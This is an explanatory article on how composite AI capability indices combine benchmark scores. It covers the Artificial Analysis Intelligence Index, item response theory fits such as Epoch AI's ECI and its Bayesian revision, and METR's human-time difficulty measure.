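# Difficulty-weighted composite indices of AI capability and how to read their scales

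## Why benchmark scores are combined into one index

A composite capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many tests. Researchers, companies and journalists use these indices to rank models, mostly large language models, and to track AI progress over time. Each model has scores on some tests and none on others, and the tests range from school mathematics to unpublished research problems. The method used to combine these incomplete results into one scale determines what a difference of five or ten points means.

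### What a benchmark can separate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers give to many AI models. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab describes the results as a table with one row per model and one column per task. Each cell records whether the model was right or wrong, or what fraction of the marks it earned, and is blank if nobody ran the test. A model's score is usually the average of its row. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, a score of 70% means that the model answered 70% of the questions correctly.

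Such a score separates models only in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives an example from each end. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and far easier test, so their scores would not reflect the difference in capability between them.

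A benchmark's floor and ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it allows, are not always 0% and 100%. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Uncertainty also grows as models approach a benchmark's ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a given model completes half the time. In early 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the width of the interval to a task set that the best models could already do nearly all of. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had only guesses of the human time for many of the long ones.

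A benchmark saturates when the best models reach its ceiling, and most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, was too hard for some models in January 2026, but nine months later many of its questions were too easy for the best ones. In January, the best model solved 11.6% of its 71 problems and several models solved none, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By October, seven leading models could each solve 30 of the 70 problems in a revised edition on every one of five attempts. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the problems had changed and the models in October could run code.

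### An average with weights set by hand

The simplest remedy is to give each model several benchmarks and average the scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its Intelligence Index. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company's staff chose the weights within each category.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Best result at launch |
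|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete multi-week business projects from thousands of files | 15% | 1812 (Elo rating) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Run office workflows across simulated business software | 5% | 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long professional documents | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software so that its maintainer would accept the change | 15% | 46% |
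| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research work in a terminal | 15% | 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without inventing answers | 15% | 48 (scale from −100 to 100) |
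| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions from many fields | 10% | 68% |

Two of the tests need converting before their scores can be combined. AA-Omniscience is split into two percentages, accuracy with a weight of 10% and avoidance of false answers with a weight of 5%. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, because judges compare the work of two models at a time. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The leading rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which contributes just under 10 points to the total.

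After that the arithmetic is plain. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. The average of the four is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. (The match is not always so close, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Elo rating when the model joins the index.)

This kind of average is easy to check, and anyone who dislikes the weights can substitute others. But it accounts for difficulty only through the choice of tests. GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA each have a weight of 5%, so ten extra percentage points on either add half a point to the total. The best model in October scored 33% on GDP.pdf and 78% on AutomationBench-AA, but the formula doesn't account for whether ten points are equally hard to gain on both.

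### What happens when the tests change

A larger problem is that tests saturate over time and stop separating the leading models. Artificial Analysis then replaces them with harder ones. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped three tests that top models had largely mastered. On one of them, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the two best models scored 96.9% and 96.7%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason in version 4.2, explaining that frontier models were improving too fast to wait for version 5. Version 4.3 followed three days later and replaced two more tests. Of the seven tests that Artificial Analysis (2025) listed in early 2025, version 5 keeps only Humanity's Last Exam, in a refined form called HLE-Diamond.

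The same models score lower on harder tests, so a total is meaningful only within its version of the index. On 2 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash a score of 59. Two days later, under version 4.2, Google ranked seventh among AI companies. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on version 5, scored 58. The lower score does not mean that the field went backwards in those eight weeks. Likewise, the top score was 51 on version 4.0 and 58 on version 5, but the seven-point difference does not measure nine months of progress. Raschka therefore keeps scores from different versions in separate fields.

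Gaps between models also change from one version of the index to the next. This affects public debate, because many people follow the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That gap was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. The 12-point figure compares Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro was counted as the open-weight leader although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models with weights already public scored 32.

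Part of the change comes from a stretched scale. Developers let users set how much effort a model spends on a problem. Between the two versions of the index, the gap between the lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, even though the models and settings were the same. A stretch of this size would turn a gap of 3 points into one of 4 to 6, which leaves about half of the 12 points unexplained.

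The tests added in version 5 explain more. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond and by 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 46%, and *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives Kimi's score as 25.5%. Multiplied by their weights, the differences on these three new tests come to about 10 of the 12 points. Kimi led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was kept from version 4.3.

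This may be because the new tests happen to cover what open-weight models do badly, or because the old tests overstated their ability. The second explanation has some support, since version 5 draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page mentions some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than others do. Comparing the two totals cannot show which explanation is right, because the tests and the weights changed together.

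A fixed average also requires a score on every test, which is a weakness. Raschka found 87 models from his gallery on the Artificial Analysis site in early November 2026, and only 15 of them had a version 5 total. Each new version therefore prevents most older models from being compared with the newest ones, so the index doesn't show long-term progress as it should.

### Estimating difficulty from the scores

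Schools faced the same problem long ago, because they set new exams every year and no two are equally hard. They addressed it with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, IRT was originally meant for comparing students who had sat different exams.

Suppose Anna scores 80% on an easy mathematics exam and Ben scores 50% on a hard one. Their marks alone do not show who is better. But if some pupils took both exams, and those who scored 80% on the easy one scored 50% on the hard one, then Anna and Ben are about equally able. The results of the pupils who took both exams make it possible to place anyone who took either one on a common scale.

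To put numbers on that scale, IRT needs a curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. The usual choice is the logistic curve. If x is ability minus difficulty, the expected score p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where e is about 2.718. The curve has the shape of a stretched S. It is nearly flat at the bottom, steepest at 50%, and flat again at the top. The logit runs the calculation backwards: it takes a score and returns the gap, as the natural logarithm of the score's odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

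| Ability minus difficulty (the logit of the score) | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

Ability rises by one unit from each row to the next, but the score rises eight times as much in the middle of the table as it does near the test's floor and ceiling. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, so we can infer only that the test-taker's ability is far below or far above the test's difficulty.

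The logit lets us calculate the distance between the two exam papers. The logit of 80% is 1.39 and the logit of 50% is 0, so the hard paper is 1.39 units above the easy one. A third pupil, Clara, scores 60% on the hard paper, which is a logit of 0.41. This puts her 1.79 units above the easy paper, where the curve predicts a score of 86%. Her lead over Ben is ten points on the hard paper and six on the easy one, but it is 0.41 units on the common scale in both cases.

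Computer scientists have applied these models to AI since at least 2015, according to a survey of earlier work in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026). Many of those studies analysed the questions within a benchmark to find out which were hard and which distinguished good AI models from bad ones. A composite index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an AI model rates as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. These ratings depend on each other, but a computer can solve for both at once, provided that enough AI models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

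This addresses both weaknesses of the fixed average. When every model does badly on a hard new benchmark, the low scores raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the models' estimated capabilities roughly unchanged. Missing scores also matter less. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the full table.

The method has drawbacks. Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model as new results come in, so an AI model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot do this cleanly, and say they chose the assumption for its simplicity. A model that excels in one field but is weak elsewhere can get a low score.

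Epoch AI launched the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in autumn 2025, and the paper by Ho and colleagues followed in December. Artificial Analysis introduced its Progress Index on 27 October 2026, the same day as version 5 of its Intelligence Index, and now publishes the two side by side. METR published its index, the MCI, on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also has an index, the AECI, which METR analysed that month, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

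## How an index infers difficulty and weights the benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on one equation. For an AI model m and a benchmark b, the expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, which makes a benchmark's difficulty the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%.

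The remaining term, α, is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty. The exam example left it out, in effect giving both papers a slope of 1. According to Ho and colleagues, the slope depends on how much the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model slightly below that level fails most of them and one slightly above it passes most, so the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the curve shallower. For example, a benchmark could have equal numbers of tasks at difficulties −3, 0 and 3, each with a slope of 1. At a capability of 0, its average score would rise less than half as fast as it would if every task had a difficulty of 0.

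### A worked example

Nobody can measure C, D or α directly. Testers have only the scores and must work backwards from them.

Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The logit of 88% is 2, so A is 2 units above the easy test. The logit of 27% is −1, so A is 1 unit below the hard test. The hard test is therefore 3 units more difficult than the easy one.

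Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, which is a logit of 0. So B's capability equals the hard test's difficulty and is 1 unit above A's. The equation also predicts that B would score 95% on the easy test.

The estimated distance between the tests depends entirely on A, the only model that took both. Suppose A's developers had trained it on the easy test's questions, so that it scored 95% instead of 88%. The estimated distance would grow from 3 units to almost 4, and B's score would rise by nearly a unit relative to every model that had taken only the easy test. If many models had taken both tests, one unusual result would distort the estimate much less.

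The index also has to infer the slopes from the scores. Suppose B takes the easy test and gets 95%, as predicted. It is then about one logit ahead of A on both tests, which is consistent with equal slopes. If B gets 98% instead, it is nearly two logits ahead on the easy test and only one on the hard test. The same difference in capability produces about twice the gap in logits on the easy test, so that test's slope must be about twice the hard test's.

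Real scores look much like this. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium effort setting, with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a gap of 2.7 logits. The smaller GPT-5 nano, at its high setting, scored 8% on FrontierMath, one logit below GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 nano's ECI was 138.8 and GPT-5 mini's was 142.0, about 3 points higher. If both models sat exactly on FrontierMath's curve, its slope would be about 0.3 logits per ECI point. But real scores scatter around the curve, so two models are not enough to determine the slope.

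### Fitting the whole table at once

Ho and colleagues had 255 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They fixed two of these by convention and estimated the other 253 from 1,324 scores. No set of values could reproduce every score exactly, so they looked for the set that came closest.

A computer fits the index by least squares. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts each model's score on each benchmark it took. It then subtracts these predictions from the actual scores, squares the differences and adds them up. It adjusts the 253 values repeatedly until this sum is as small as possible, which takes a few seconds.

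Ho and colleagues also used regularization, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated values. Without it, a few extreme scores could send an estimate towards infinity. For example, if a model scored 0% on every test, the fit would keep improving as its estimated capability fell. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method needs models that connect the benchmarks.

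The fit is good but far from exact. Its mean squared error of 0.0098 means its predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points. For a model scoring near 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a ten-point error shifts the implied capability by 0.4 units, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 in the same paper. A single benchmark therefore gives only a rough estimate of a model's capability, and most of the precision comes from combining several.

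### Why the scale needs anchors

The scores alone cannot settle where zero is or how large a unit is. The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every C and every D changes nothing. Stretching the scale tenfold changes nothing either, provided that every slope shrinks to a tenth. Models A and B and their two tests show this:

| | Original scale | Shifted by 100 | Stretched tenfold |
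|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the easy test | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Capability of model A | 2 | 102 | 20 |
| Difficulty of the hard test | 3 | 103 | 30 |
| Capability of model B | 3 | 103 | 30 |
| Slope of both tests | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected score of A on the easy test | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Expected score of A on the hard test | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because different sets of values give identical predictions and no amount of data can distinguish between them. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale, which they do by using an anchor to fix the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande as the anchor, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

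With those two values, the equation reduces to σ(C), so a model's capability in the paper's raw units is the logit of its expected score on WinoGrande. GPT-4, at 1.60, should score 83%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%.

The choice of anchor should affect only the units in which models are compared. In practice it also affects the comparison slightly, because the regularization penalty depends on where zero lies. When Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as anchors, the estimates changed very little.

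The ECI uses two AI models as anchors instead of a benchmark. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range, and says it may revisit these two points. The conversion from any other scale is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The paper lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with raw scores of 1.81 and 1.97. One raw unit equals about 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on which version is the anchor. Slopes shrink by the same factor, so WinoGrande's slope of 1 becomes 0.03 or 0.04 per ECI point. Epoch AI's published slopes look small only because an ECI point is a small unit.

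### The Bayesian version of 2026

In late 2026, Epoch AI kept the same equation but replaced least squares with a Bayesian method. Least squares produces a single best value for each unknown, whereas a Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values, with a probability for each. It starts from a prior, which describes what values are plausible before anyone looks at the scores, and then uses the scores to revise it.

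A computer does this by drawing thousands of sets of values, each containing a capability for every AI model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Sets that fit the scores well turn up more often. Epoch AI publishes each model's average capability across the draws, along with a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical assumptions are right, the model's true capability has a 90% chance of lying in that interval.

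The priors on capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, so they have little influence on the result. Slopes must be positive, and the model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless its own scores are strong evidence for a different one.

#### How the method handles noise

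Actual scores scatter around the curve, partly because models have different strengths and partly because testers run the same benchmark in different ways. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere, even though it means much more when the expected score is 98% than when it is 50%.

The Bayesian version therefore describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. If p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation of the actual scores is

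standard deviation = 2s √(p(1 − p))

With a noise level s of 10%, the typical scatter is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Epoch AI estimates s separately for each benchmark, so benchmarks whose scores scatter more widely around their curves have less influence.

#### What the intervals leave out

During sampling, Epoch AI fixes the scale by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, rather than by anchoring it to a single benchmark or model. It then converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exactly 130 and GPT-5 to exactly 150. These two models therefore have no intervals of their own, although their scores are as noisy as any other model's. The other models' intervals include the uncertainty about these two.

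The effect grows with distance from the anchors. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the true distance between the two anchors is 5% larger than estimated, and nothing else changes, that model drops by about one point, to 169. A model at 152 drops by only a tenth of a point.

#### Why Epoch AI changed the method

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty, and direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI already published intervals before the change. For example, it gave OpenAI's o1-mini a value of 136.6 with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The error bars in the 2025 paper had a weaker basis. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best value until the misfit had grown by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. They chose the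 5% threshold, so the bars don't correspond to any particular probability.

The larger gain is being able to compare two models directly. Their separate intervals aren't enough to calculate the probability that one is better, because the errors are related. Both models may have taken the same benchmarks, and both estimates depend on the same anchors. Each Bayesian draw includes both models' capabilities, so the probability is the share of draws in which one exceeds the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. A normal fit uses at least 4,000 draws, and 72% means that Astra exceeds Opus 5.5 in about 2,900 of every 4,000. That probability is too low to settle the order of the two models, and a plain ranking would not show this uncertainty.

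The index values themselves barely moved. For models stronger than GPT-4, Bogaart and colleagues report an average change of about one ECI point.

### What "weighted by difficulty" means

No step in the ECI calculation multiplies a score by the difficulty of its benchmark to make ten percentage points on a hard test count for more than ten on an easy one. Epoch AI's launch description of the index, which advertised "difficulty-based task weighting", suggests otherwise.

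For a model with only one score, difficulty enters by addition. Solving the equation for capability gives

C = D + logit(score) / α

A score of 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 puts a model at 130, and the same score on one with a difficulty of 150 puts it at 150. In this sense, models get a higher ECI if they do better on harder benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* puts it.

Weights matter once a model has several scores, because each score usually implies a slightly different capability. How much each score counts depends on the fitting method.

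#### Pass or fail on single questions

The equation comes from the standard two-parameter IRT model, which schools apply to single questions. Each question has a difficulty and a slope, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most likely ability for a pupil is the one that satisfies

sum over all questions of α × (result − expected result) = 0

The only weight in this formula is the slope. Difficulty affects the expected result, but it does not make a right answer worth more.

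Dora and Emil take a test of six questions that all have the same slope. Dora gets only the three hardest right, and Emil gets only the three easiest right. Both get the same estimated ability because each has three right answers. Dora's success on the hard questions suggests that she is very able, but her failure on the easy ones suggests the opposite to the same degree. When the slopes are equal and everyone answers the same questions, the ranking depends only on the number of right answers, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't affect it.

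Difficulty matters when people take different tests, as Anna and Ben did. AI models are usually in this position.

#### Average scores on whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues fitted average scores instead of single answers, and least squares weights them differently. The best capability for a model is the one at which a small change no longer reduces the sum of squared misses. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero, and leaving out the small regularization penalty, gives

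sum over all benchmarks of α p(1 − p) × (actual score − p) = 0

where p is again the expected score. A benchmark's pull on the estimate is therefore proportional to α p(1 − p). This is the steepness of the benchmark's curve at the point where the model stands, in other words how much the expected score rises for each unit of capability.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards the floor and the ceiling:

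| Expected score | p(1 − p) | Pull compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 4% |

Difficulty affects a test's weight only through p, and greater difficulty can raise or lower that weight. For model A in the worked example, the hard test has almost twice the weight of the easy one, because 27% is closer to 50% than 88% is. For a weaker model that scores 50% on the easy test, the hard test has less than a fifth of the easy test's weight.

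#### How the Bayesian version differs

The beta distribution has less scatter near the floor and the ceiling, so a miss of a given size is less likely there and counts for more. For scores that are not too extreme, this cancels the factor p(1 − p) almost exactly. The weight on each percentage point of a miss then depends on the slope and the benchmark's noise, much as it depends on the slope for single questions. But a benchmark still adds the most precision to an estimate when the model scores near 50%. Its contribution is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p)/s², so halving the benchmark's noise quadruples it.

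The beta distribution gives scores near 0% or 100% more influence than they had under least squares. It effectively works with the logit of the actual score, which is infinite at 100%, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. The logit of 99.9% is 6.9. It would be 9.2 if Epoch AI had chosen 99.99%, although a benchmark of 100 questions can't distinguish the two scores. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this arbitrary choice affects the index.

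### Whether harder benchmarks are more informative

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model can lead some benchmarks without having a higher ECI partly because "performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability". The formula for the weights shows that this claim is true for only some models.

If two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1 per ECI point and their difficulties are 145 and 170, a model at 174, the ECI record Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026, should score 95% on the easier benchmark and 60% on the harder one. Under least squares, the harder benchmark pulls that model's estimated ECI about five times as strongly as the easier one. A model at 125 should score 12% and 1%, and the easier benchmark pulls its estimate nearly ten times as strongly as the harder one.

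If slopes and noise are equal, the most informative benchmark is the one whose difficulty is closest to the model's capability. Epoch AI's statement is a fair rule for the best models, which have mastered most of the older and easier benchmarks, but it is wrong as a general rule. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that scores near 0% or 100% do a poor job of showing which model is more capable. Its other description of the index, as giving more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal", is more accurate.

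Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. Suppose the best model is at 170 and scores 5% on a new benchmark. The logit of 5% is −2.9, so the benchmark's difficulty is 29 points above the model if its slope is 0.1, but only 15 points above if its slope is 0.2. Until some model gets a middling score, there is little evidence about which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

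#### Two benchmarks of equal difficulty

The slope can matter as much as the difficulty. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, and ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Epoch AI gives both a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

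The next table gives Epoch AI's expected scores for models at ECI 140, 145 and 150. The other values are calculated from the equation, including how much each expected score rises per ECI point, which measures how strongly the benchmark influences a model's ECI under least squares.

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI | WeirdML: percentage points gained per ECI point | ARC-AGI: percentage points gained per ECI point |
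|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 145 | 49% | 48% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% | 0.7 | 0.05 |

For models scoring near the two benchmarks' shared difficulty, ARC-AGI has more than two and a half times the influence of WeirdML. WeirdML has more influence for models scoring below roughly 134 or above roughly 157. At 174, it has 13 times the influence of ARC-AGI, because a model at that level solves almost every ARC-AGI puzzle but still has room to improve on WeirdML. If the weights depended only on difficulty, the two benchmarks would count equally for every model.

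A steep benchmark separates models sharply within a narrow range of capability but is useless outside it. A shallow one separates them less sharply but over a wider range, so it stays useful for longer as models improve. An index that covers many years needs either some shallow benchmarks or a steady supply of new steep ones of increasing difficulty.

### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

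Ho and colleagues used averages because results for single questions are not available for many benchmarks, and they wanted to include a wide variety of tasks. This choice has a drawback, which they illustrate by splitting a benchmark in two.

Splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight relative to the others. Suppose a model has taken three benchmarks that affect its capability estimate equally. The mathematics benchmark implies a capability of 2.0 and the other two each imply 1.4, so the estimate is close to the average, 1.6. If someone randomly divides the mathematics questions into two halves and enters them as separate benchmarks, each half implies about 2.0 and the average rises to about 1.7. The model's answers haven't changed, but its estimated capability rises because mathematics now contributes two of the four squared misses instead of one of three.

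This could not happen with single questions, because each answer would count once whichever half it was in. With averages, a subject's weight depends on how many separate benchmarks its questions are spread across. If three research groups each publish a test of school science, science counts three times, whereas it would count once if they published one large test together.

The Bayesian version corrects part of the problem by estimating the noise of each benchmark. Half a benchmark has half as many questions, so luck affects its score more, its estimated noise rises and its weight falls. But luck is only one source of noise. A model that is unusually good at mathematics will beat its expected score on both halves of a mathematics benchmark for the same reason. The equation has no term for this, so the fit treats the two halves as independent evidence. As a result, they get too much weight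 and the credible interval is too narrow.

An average score also doesn't show how many questions it is based on. MMLU, an exam with about 16,000 questions from dozens of academic subjects, enters a least-squares fit as one average, just like a benchmark with 50 questions. The standard deviation due to chance for a score near 50% is about 7 percentage points on a 50-question test and less than half a point on MMLU.

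Faulty questions are also harder to find from an average score. If the answer key is wrong, strong models tend to "fail" a question that weak models sometimes get right by guessing. With results for single questions, testers can see that the question's slope is near zero or negative and remove it. In an average, the faulty question only lowers the highest score a perfect model could reach.

Ho and colleagues call question-level results a promising direction for future work, but whoever builds an index from them would still have to decide how much each subject should count. If every question counted equally, MMLU would contribute 320 times as many observations as a 50-question benchmark, and could dominate the estimates for all models that did not yet score near its maximum.

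## How other indices use difficulty

The ECI estimates the difficulty of its tests entirely from AI models' scores on them. Artificial Analysis does the same with its own data. Other researchers set difficulty before looking at any AI model's answers, either by timing people on the tasks or by rating each question against a written scale.

The choice of difficulty measure matters even for simple arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. On an IRT scale with slopes of 1, the exercise is then about 2.5 units harder than a single addition. It is also harder when difficulty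 is measured by human completion time, because a person needs about ten times as long for it. But the individual additions are no harder, so a rater who judged only the arithmetic would give the exercise and the single addition the same difficulty.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis uses IRT in its Progress Index so that people can compare models released years apart. Its Intelligence Index doesn't allow this comparison because the tests keep changing. On its *AI Trends* page, the company therefore uses the Progress Index to chart how countries and open-weight models have advanced over time, and the Intelligence Index to rank the laboratories' current best models.

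The Progress Index also provides the thresholds for charts of price and speed. The company can measure how much cheaper a given level of capability has become only if that level means the same thing at both dates being compared.

#### One tester instead of many

The ECI combines scores from testers who run benchmarks in different ways. The Progress Index uses only Artificial Analysis' own evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company tests every model under identical conditions, with consistent prompts and up to 30 retries when a request fails. This consistency should reduce the scatter around each test's curve.

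But a quirk in how the company sets up a test affects every score on it. On GDP.pdf, for example, models that accept images usually receive pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, and the others receive only the text. A text-only model may score lower because it reasons less well or because it can't see the charts. An IRT fit would give it a lower capability estimate in either case.

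The charts also show each model at whichever effort setting scored highest. The setting can change a score substantially. On the Intelligence Index, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Part of a rise in the Progress Index over time could therefore come from higher spending per problem.

#### What happens when a test changes

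An IRT index has to treat a revised test as a separate test. When Artificial Analysis replaced saturated questions in AA-Omniscience with new ones, models scored 2 points lower on average. If the index gave both versions the same difficulty, models tested on the new version would look slightly weaker than equally capable models tested on the old one.

Changing the scoring rule can have a much larger effect on a test's difficulty than changing the questions. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. A model that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently, passes about a quarter of the tasks. If the test gave credit for each criterion separately, the same answers would earn 90%. With a slope of 1, the stricter rule makes the test more than 3 units harder.

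Retired tests remain useful in an IRT index because they can link older models to newer ones. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index dropped three tests, including SciCode, which covers scientific programming, but models tested on both SciCode and a newer test can still provide that link.

Artificial Analysis describes the Progress Index as a scale that "stays consistent over time", which is compatible with two ways of extending it. The company could refit the whole scale when new results arrive, as Epoch AI does, or it could freeze the old difficulties and calibrate only the new tests. Suppose it first estimates a test's difficulty at 2.0, and later results suggest 2.3. Refitting would use the later results to raise the scores of models that took only that test by 0.3. Freezing would keep the published scores stable, but the error would remain and carry over to any new test that the company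 calibrates on those models.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon uses a clock to set difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people attempt the same tasks as the AI models, generally with the same instructions and tools, and try to finish as quickly as possible. If t is the time a task takes them and h is a model's time horizon, the model's expected rate of success is

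success rate = σ(α (ln h − ln t))

This is the ECI's equation with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. When t = h, the expected success rate is 50%. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI model works on it.

Because METR measures t, the time people take, separately from the models' results, the scale needs no anchor model. An hour means the same thing whichever models METR tests. Earlier models' horizons can still change if METR revises the tasks or corrects the human times.

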